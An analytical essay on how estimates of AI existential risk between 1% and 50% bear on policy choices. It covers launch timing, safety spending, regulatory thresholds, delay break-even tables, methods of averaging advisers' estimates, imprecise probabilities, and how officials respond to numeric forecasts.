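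Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and research cuts the remaining AI risk by 10% each year. Humanity should launch once the AI risk falls to about 0.94%. That means waiting about seven months if the risk starts at 1%, 22 years if it starts at 10% and 38 years if it starts at 50%. In Bostrom's model, with the same rate of progress, people should launch immediately at 10%. So two people who agree that the risk is 10% can differ by 22 years on when to launch because one of them counts only people alive today.

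Bostrom also considers a government that doesn't know the risk but can test the AI. If a system has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, it fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the government initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Under the best policy, it waits an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, and 4.9 years if it was 50%. A government could therefore respond differently to a 1% risk and a 50% risk without deciding in advance which it faced, if it was willing to delay when systems failed tests.

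### How much should governments spend on reducing the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that a government should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumes that spending a share x of GDP each year lowers the risk from δ₀ to

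δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In this formula, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove and α is how effective the spending is. In Jones's main example, money can remove at most half the risk, spending an entire year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk, and any catastrophe comes after ten years. Jones calculates that the best level of spending is zero for a risk of 0.1%, 15.8% of GDP a year for a risk of 1%, and 23.2% for a risk of 2%.

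These percentages look too high on the March 2025 draft's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP, since Jones values the rest of an average life at about 120 years of consumption. The equation seems to use single years for the value of life but ten-year periods for spending. Dividing the value of life by ten puts both in the same units and gives the table's last column. Jones doesn't give separate results for 10% and 50%, so those rows extend his equation.

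| Starting risk | Best yearly spending, Jones's equation | Best yearly spending, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | None |
| 2% | 23.2% | None |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 32.6% |

With this change, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%, so whether to spend anything depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%. But other assumptions matter almost as much. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, it should spend about 5% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best spending at a 10% risk falls from 15.8% of GDP to 7.2%. And the figure of $10 million per life comes from what people pay to avoid much smaller dangers, often around 1 in 10,000, so it is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid a 50% chance of death.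 Jones has said that he can't give the exact right amount to spend (Gilson, 2026).

Some safety projects could still be worth funding at a 1% risk, even though Jones's model recommends spending nothing. His formula limits how much risk even the first dollar can remove, and it assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk. A government could probably find some small projects that reduce risk much more per dollar.

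In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a set of projects that includes vaccines, systems to detect new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the set to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an average of about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life and a high discount rate of 7%, the benefit is $646 billion.

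The package therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, which is 6.2% of a 1% risk, 0.62% of a 10% risk, or 0.12% of a 50% risk. If the projects remove 5% of the risk, they are not worth $400 billion when the risk is 1%, but are easily worth it when the risk is 10% or 50%. Shulman and Thornley's starting estimate is a 1.85% risk over the decade from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined.

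Changing their other assumptions can affect the result more than a tenfold change in the risk. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the projects' effect than 0.1, and using it makes the benefit five times as large. Valuing a life at $11.8 million and using a 3% discount rate multiplies the benefit by about another 2.5. Together, these changes raise the benefit from 1.6 times the cost to more than 20 times, with the same starting risk.

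The AI part of the package is much easier to decide on. Shulman and Thornley think AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. On their most cautious assumptions, that spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, less than one six-hundredth of a 1% risk. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% should therefore both support the spending, unless they think it would achieve almost nothing.

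Giving weight to future generations usually makes preventing extinction more valuable, but a high estimate of the risk can reduce that added value. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes a simple model, discussed by the philosopher David Thorstad, in which humanity faces the same extinction risk every century. Removing all of this century's risk is worth at most one century of human life, because extinction may come in the next. Removing one percentage point is therefore worth a full century if the risk is 1% per century, a tenth of a century if it is 10%, and a fiftieth if it is 50%. Anyone who thinks the danger is high now but will soon pass can reject this conclusion.

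### What risks do regulators tolerate elsewhere?

The US nuclear regulator's guidelines allow about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release of radiation. Under US aviation guidance, any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

A 1% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the guideline for a large release of radiation. Spread over a century, 1% is about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as the guideline for core damage. But a damaged core may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill billions. By any standard that gets stricter as the possible harm grows, 1%, 10% and 50% are all far too high.

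The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI developers to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build it. He calls this chance the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton and his colleagues considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton later put the acceptable odds at a few in a million.

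A regulator using a limit like Compton's could refuse a licence based on a very rough estimate, because 1% and 50% would both be far above the limit. Approving a system would be much harder. A developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million. Nobody can run those trials with a system that might escape control. Compton's colleagues could rely on a theory of nuclear reactions instead, but AI developers have no comparable theory of when a system will stay under control.

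Bostrom would object to applying these limits to AI. A country can usually do without one particular reactor or aircraft without losing much, but he points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might prevent. But regulators set their limits partly because the people in danger didn't choose the risk, and nobody has asked the world's population whether it would risk death for a chance to live for 1,400 years. Someone who uses Compton's limit would refuse to launch at a 1% risk of doom, while someone who uses Bostrom's simplest rule would launch at 50%, so their disagreement has very little to do with their probability estimates.

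### Audits, a short slowdown and a long halt

Audits of AI companies require the least agreement about the risk. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. If such evaluators cost little, they are worth having even if the risk is only 1%, like the monitoring in the earlier example of three policies.

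Amodei also asked for a slowdown of one or two years, which is harder to justify if the risk is low. In Bostrom's simplest model, a delay saves lives only if it lowers the risk enough to offset the deaths that occur during the wait. The table shows how much of the risk a delay would have to remove to break even, counting only people alive today and applying no discounting.

| Length of delay | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 50% |
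|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Never breaks even | 22% of the risk | 2.4% of the risk |
| 2 years | Never breaks even | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10 years | Never breaks even | Never breaks even | 27% |
| 30 years | Never breaks even | Never breaks even | Never breaks even |

If the risk is 1%, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would lose more years of life than it saved. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%. If this means that everyone dies, a one-year delay would need to remove about 7% of that risk to save as many years of life as it lost, and a two-year delay about 15%.

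Whether a slowdown can achieve this depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, research removes 5% of the risk in a year before developers build the system but about 43% in the year after. A one-year delay before they build it would be worthwhile if the risk were 50% but not if it were 10% or 25%, while a one-year delay afterward would be worthwhile at all three levels.

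A company with a lead over its rivals could slow down by itself, but Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead. A one- or two-year slowdown would therefore need an agreement between companies or governments.

The case for a long international halt usually relies either on a very high probability of doom or on the interests of future generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Others think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify an indefinite ban. In the table, a 30-year delay never breaks even at 10% or 50%, so anyone who supports one at either probability must be giving weight to something besides the life expectancy of people alive today, most obviously future generations. In Binder's model, a 10% risk justified waiting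 22 years.

A halt could fail even if the risk is high. Bostrom warns that work might continue in secret or move to less cautious countries, that governments might exempt their armed forces, and that enforcing a ban could require a dangerous amount of state power. Computers would also keep improving, so AI might advance very suddenly when the halt ended. Two people who both put the risk at 50% can therefore disagree about a treaty if one expects it to hold and the other expects countries to cheat. Bostrom doesn't think his models are enough to support any particular policy.

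### Does a doom figure explain someone's policy views?

Liron Shapira, host of the debate show Doom Debates, says that asking for someone's doom figure may yield only about one bit of useful information, which is whether the figure is between 10% and 90% or the person is very confident one way or the other. He wouldn't bother arguing about 30% against 70%. But he says that more than a third of his guests don't accept the 10% to 90% range, and that people's policy arguments often follow from their figures.

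His example is a debate between Tegmark, who puts the risk above 90%, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, who puts it below 0.1%. Shapira thought the debate became much clearer once they gave these figures, which he believed largely explained their disagreement about policy.

A single bit recording whether someone's estimate is between 10% and 90% wouldn't distinguish Tegmark from Ball, because both are outside that range. A listener also needs to know which side of the range each is on. Sorting people into low, middle and high groups provides at most 1.58 bits, which is still very little information.

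Their disagreement is also unusually large. The odds implied by 90% are about 9,000 times those implied by 0.1%, whereas the odds at 50% are only 99 times those at 1%. A 9,000-fold gap would matter in nearly every model in this section, but many disagreements about AI policy are between people who say 10% and others who say 50%. Shapira's middle group includes both, although under Bostrom's model one can launch immediately while the other waits nine years.

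Learning one bit about a person's doom figure also gives a listener less than one bit about their policy views. Suppose two-thirds of guests are in the middle group, and 80% of them support strict regulation, compared with 20% of the other guests. Learning which group a guest is in then gives a listener only about a quarter of a bit about whether that guest supports strict regulation.

People may also choose their doom figures to suit the policies they already prefer. Someone who distrusts government may look harder for reasons to think AI is safe, and someone who wants to restrain AI companies may find the arguments for doom more convincing. Or a third belief may explain both the figure and the policy preference. One participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recalls that arguing over a well-defined doom figure was frustrating but helped him see that people mainly disagreed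 about whether AI would transform the world this century. Anyone who thinks it won't has reason both to give a low figure and to oppose costly regulation.

Surveys give some evidence about how closely risk estimates and policy preferences are connected. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 41% to 51% of AI researchers put the risk at about 10% or more. But about 35% said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while about 38% preferred faster progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress had put the risk at 10% or more, at least one in seven of the researchers with estimates that high would not have preferred slower progress.

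About 70% of the researchers thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. The median doom figure on the general question was 5%. If the randomly assigned groups who answered different questions were alike, at least a fifth of all the researchers wanted more safety research while giving a figure of 5% or less. These results fit the models, in which a low figure is enough to justify cheap research but not always a slowdown.

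The survey can't show which belief came first. A better test would be to give new evidence about the risk to a randomly chosen group of researchers, then ask all the researchers to estimate the risk and say whether they support particular policies. If the evidence raised people's doom figures from 5% to 20% but didn't change their support for a slowdown, their policy views probably didn't depend on those figures.

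## What can be done with a range such as 1% to 50%?

Suppose a minister trusts three advisers equally, and they put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. The plain average is 20.3%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds. The three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and the cube root of their product is about 0.104, which is a probability of 9.4%.

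The 50% estimate accounts for more than four-fifths of the plain average. The table shows how both averages change when one adviser gives a different figure.

| Advisers' figures | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 25% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 17.8% |

If an adviser lowers an estimate from 1% to 0.001%, the sum of all the estimates falls from 61% by less than one percentage point, so the plain average hardly changes. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so the same thousandfold drop divides it by ten.

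The plain average is right if exactly one adviser is right and each is equally likely to be that one. For example, suppose three urns each hold 100 balls, of which 1, 10 and 50 are red. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, the chance of red is 20.3%, and anyone who bet as if it were 9.4% would lose money on average.

The geometric mean of the odds suits noisy guesses made from the same evidence. If the evidence best supports 1%, and three people estimate 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the plain average is 3.7%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who has compared ways of combining forecasts, recommends the geometric mean as the default but the plain average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

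Doom figures mix the two cases, but AI researchers' answers vary far more than day-to-day noise would explain, and people who disagree about AI usually have different theories of it. That favours the plain average, though not equal weights. If the minister gave 80% of the weight to the adviser who said 1% and split the rest equally among the others, the plain average would be 6.8%.

The averages also change differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose all three advisers agree that a new finding is nine times as likely if the danger is real. Their figures rise from 1%, 10% and 50% to 8.3%, 50% and 90%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 48% whether the minister updates the old average or averages the new figures. The plain average gives 70% if the minister updates the old average, but 49% if the minister averages the new figures. To get 70% from the new figures, the minister has to give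 more weight to the adviser who said 50%, because that adviser considered the finding more likely than the others did.

### “Dissolving AI Risk”

Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much can depend on the choice of average. Bates asked 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic about six steps to catastrophe, adapted from a model by Joe Carlsmith. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI systems growing powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems. The product of the six averages is 18.7%. The same people's direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

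Bates then used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each forecast multiplied six answers, one for each step, taken from randomly chosen respondents. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. One low answer is enough to make the result low. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. The geometric mean of the odds across the 5,000 forecasts was 1.6%, which Bates offers as the best estimate of the risk.

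The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has seen any aliens. Scott Alexander explained their idea by imagining that God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that none exist. One reader of Bates's essay replied that this reasoning doesn't apply to AI, because the numbers Bates averages are already probabilities. If a coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

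Bates's own results show that the reader is right. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, so it can't be 1.6%. The plain average of the 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%.

Another critic made the same point with a bet. You win $80 if two coins both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The plain average is 25%, which correctly implies an average gain of $5. If you instead used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9%, you would expect to lose money and turn the bet down.

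Mixing different people's answers lowers the estimate too. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, an average of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because all six answers come from Bjorn only once in 64 tries. But someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others for the same reasons.

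Bates found some correlation between the survey answers, mostly involving the step about how hard alignment is, but thought the main result would hold anyway. However, when Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the plain average was 17.3%, nearly twice the average from mixing different respondents' answers.

Very low answers also pulled the geometric mean down a lot. At another reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The choice of model also matters. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires all six steps. If there were instead six independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the total risk would be 47%.

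Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft explains in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates's more useful claim is that a middling average can hide a split between low-risk and high-risk worlds, which call for different plans.

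A 10% risk could mean an even chance of 1% or 19%, or it could mean a one-in-ten chance of near-certain doom and a nine-in-ten chance of almost complete safety. A government can treat both as 10% if it has to decide today on a policy that removes the same share of the risk in every world. The split matters if the government can find out which world it is in before deciding, or if the policy works better in one world than in another.

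### Should the minister average the range at all?

Some philosophers would tell the minister to keep believing "1% to 50%". Such a range is an imprecise probability, which represents a belief with a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. James Joyce defends the idea in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), arguing that a belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it.

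In Scott Alexander's earlier example, a fair coin and an unspecified process both got 50%. Joyce would keep 50% for the coin and use a range for the process. Treating every possible bias of an unknown coin as equally likely implies things that the evidence doesn't support, such as a chance of exactly 10% that the coin lands heads between 40% and 50% of the time. The minister's 20.3% likewise depends on giving each adviser a weight of one-third, which the minister chose only because there was no reason to choose other weights.

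In the earlier example, strict licensing of powerful AI systems had a decision threshold of 5%, which lies inside the minister's range, so the range alone doesn't settle the decision. One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here is a risk of 50%. A catastrophe would cost 100, so doing nothing at that risk loses 50 on average. Licensing costs 0.5 and lowers the risk to 45%, for a total average loss of 45.5. Under this rule, the minister should therefore adopt licensing.

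A more conservative rule is to act only if acting is worthwhile at every probability in the range. Licensing is worthwhile at 10% and 50% but not at 1%, so under this rule the minister should reject it. The table adds the other two policies from that example and compares each policy with doing nothing.

| Rule | Monitoring (threshold 0.4%) | Licensing (threshold 5%) | Long halt (threshold 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
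| Plain average, 20.3% | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| Geometric mean of odds, 9.4% | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| Best worst case | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Every probability agrees | Adopt | Reject | Reject |

For these policies, the worst-case rule amounts to assuming a 50% risk, so an adviser's excellent evidence for a lower figure would not change the choice as long as someone else still said 50%. The answer also depends on what counts as the worst case. If results are measured by net benefit over doing nothing, the worst result of licensing is a loss of 0.40, at a risk of 1%, and the rule then favors doing nothing.

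The unanimity rule has the opposite defect, because the adviser with the lowest figure can block a new policy alone. It also favours existing policy. If the country already had a licensing law, the advisers would disagree about repealing it too, so the law would stay.

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that no rule for acting on a range is satisfactory. His argument uses a pair of bets, adapted here for someone who puts the chance that a treaty will collapse this year at 1% to 50%. Bet A pays $2 if the treaty survives and costs $8 if it collapses. Bet B costs $1 if the treaty survives and pays $9 if it collapses. Taking both earns $1 whatever happens.

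Bet A is favourable only if the chance of collapse is below 20%, and bet B only if it is above 10%. Someone who accepts a bet only if it is favourable across the whole range will therefore refuse A and then B, as will someone who judges each bet by its worst case. Either person gives up the guaranteed dollar from taking the two bets together. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

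Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person would consider both bets together and take both. Elga answers that someone who has already refused A faces exactly the same choice about B as someone who was never offered A, so it's hard to see why the first refusal should force them to accept B. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational belief, but less of one for a minister, who can usually consider several policies as a package. Elga's argument also doesn't help the minister choose between 9.4% and 20.3%. A range can be the more honest description of the evidence even if the minister needs a single number to make a decision.

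### Reporting a number and how much it might move

A speaker can also give one number and say how uncertain it is. Lewis thinks rounding loses some accuracy even when a test can't detect the loss, so he recommends reporting a best guess with its resilience, meaning how little he would expect it to change with more thought or evidence. For example, a forecaster could say that the chance of a famine is 12% but that another five hours of work would probably move her estimate by six points. Or she could give a range for what a group of superforecasters would say. Lewis suggests giving this kind of range when nobody will ever learn the "right" probability, as with doom figures.

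If the minister thinks a thorough investigation would settle on 1%, 10% or 50%, with equal probability, the minister would report "20%, but I'd expect an investigation to move this by about 20 points". An investigation wouldn't move the 20% chance of drawing the one red ball from an urn of five balls. Both figures would justify the same bet today, but only the minister has a reason to pay for more research.

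The possible movements up and down have to balance on average, because a forecaster who says 20% but expects further work to lower the figure should already be giving a lower one. The forecaster can also test a stated resilience, in a way that isn't possible for a doom figure, by doing the extra five hours of work and seeing how far the number moves.

Even so, a listener like the man in the pub, who takes exact figures as a sign of expertise, may ignore the rest of the sentence. Lewis replies that people will fix on any number they hear, so it might as well be the most accurate one. He admits that "roughly 10%" sometimes conveys the speaker's belief better. But a listener who hears "roughly" can't tell whether the speaker would be surprised by 30%.

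Words alone can be much worse than a numerical range. Friedman, Baker and colleagues report that the general who gave President Kennedy's Bay of Pigs plan "a fair chance of success" had expected readers to understand this as "not too good".

### How do officials react to numbers?

Intelligence agencies have made a similar objection for decades, arguing that numbers make a guess look scientific and could push leaders into rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public.

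In the first experiment, people read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some, chosen at random, read probabilities in words, and the rest read them in numbers. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it was "likely" that the hostages were at a compound in Syria, or thought there was a "65 percent chance" that they were. Participants then rated their support for the mission and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

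Numbers did not make people more eager to act. In the main group of 208 officials, support for acting was 0.10 points lower with numbers than with words, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the public it was 0.45 points lower. A second group of 199 officials read only about the rescue. Their average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

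Officials who saw numbers may have supported the rescue mission less because the numbers made it sound riskier, not because numbers make people cautious. The researchers replaced "likely" with 65%, "very likely" with 80% and "unlikely" with 35%, but according to an earlier review that they cite, people usually take these phrases to mean about 69%, 85% and 16%. The "unlikely" event was that the raid would kill or injure civilians, and 35% is a much higher risk than officials would have read into that word. The officials did see a scale with all seven phrases in order, which may have reduced the difference. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave the explanation for the lower support to future research.

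The experiment is good evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless. It is weaker evidence on whether "12%" sounds more expert than "about 10%", because it compared words with round numbers and told all participants that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. It also provides little evidence about how a doom figure would affect a government's AI policy. In the experiment, the cautious choice was not to launch a raid, but people disagree about whether caution on AI means building it slowly or avoiding drastic restrictions.

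In the second experiment, participants made their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some used percentages and others chose from seven phrases. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted the phrases into numbers and rounded the percentages just as coarsely. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used phrases, and the gap among the public was 11%. Other ways of converting the phrases reduced the officials' gap to between 6% and 11%.

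People who used percentages were too sure of themselves. The officials' estimates averaged 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used phrases. One possible reason is that someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt may come down from 100% to 95% when using numbers, but would choose "very likely" when using phrases, and that covers probabilities as low as 80%. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the loss of accuracy. Among those who did better than the median, there was no significant difference between numbers and phrases.

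This finding is compatible with the losses from rounding in the forecasting tournaments. Rounding discards information that a forecaster already has, while a list of phrases can stop a careless forecaster from going to extremes. Many people who give a doom figure have never practised forecasting, so they may be more like the careless forecaster. But practice may not need to take long. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

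An organisation that prefers words to numbers can at least choose phrases based on how people interpret them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) made lists of probability phrases this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and people understood them better than the official lists used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by American and British intelligence.

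### Official scales for rare disasters

Scales for unlikely events need narrow bands near zero. The British government's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face, divides likelihood into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, so the bands are roughly equal in width on a logarithmic scale.

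Five equal bands would each cover 20 percentage points, so 1% and 10% would both be in the lowest. On the register's scale, 10% is in the fourth band and 1% is on the boundary between the second and third.

The difference is even clearer over five years, the period that the register uses for accidents and natural hazards. The table converts long-range doom figures to five-year figures, assuming that the risk is the same every year until 2100.

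| Risk by 2100 | Risk over five years | Register's band | Band on a scale of five equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | Below 0.2% | 0–20% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.2–1% | 0–20% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 1–5% | 0–20% |

The register's scale is less useful for distinguishing between high probabilities, because five-year risks of 30% and 90% both go in the top band. That hardly matters for floods and power cuts, but with AI doom it would group people who find it fairly unlikely with people who are almost certain of it.

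Officials often combine likelihood with harm in a risk matrix, a grid in which a hazard's cell decides its priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a grid can rank hazards in the wrong order. A simple matrix has two levels of likelihood, divided at 50%, and two levels of harm, divided at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hazard that is low on both is a low priority, and one that is high on one is a medium priority.

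Suppose hazard A has a 10% chance of causing harm of 0.65, and hazard B has a 40% chance of causing harm of 0.35. The matrix rates A as a medium priority and B as a low one. But A's expected harm is 0.065 and B's is 0.14, more than twice as much. Whenever each hazard's likelihood and harm add up to 0.75, as they do here, every hazard in a medium cell has a smaller expected harm than every hazard in the low cell, so officials would do better by choosing at random. Cox's example depends on the more harmful hazards being less likely, which is common among real disasters.

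Logarithmic bands limit the mistake but don't eliminate it. Suppose each band covers a factor of five in both likelihood and harm, and officials rank hazards by adding the two band numbers. The hazard with the higher total can still have the smaller expected harm, but never by more than a factor of five.

This guarantee fails when a band has no upper limit. The National Risk Register's highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so it would include both a heatwave that killed 1,500 people and human extinction. A government that put AI catastrophe on that grid would lose far more information about the size of the disaster than about its probability.
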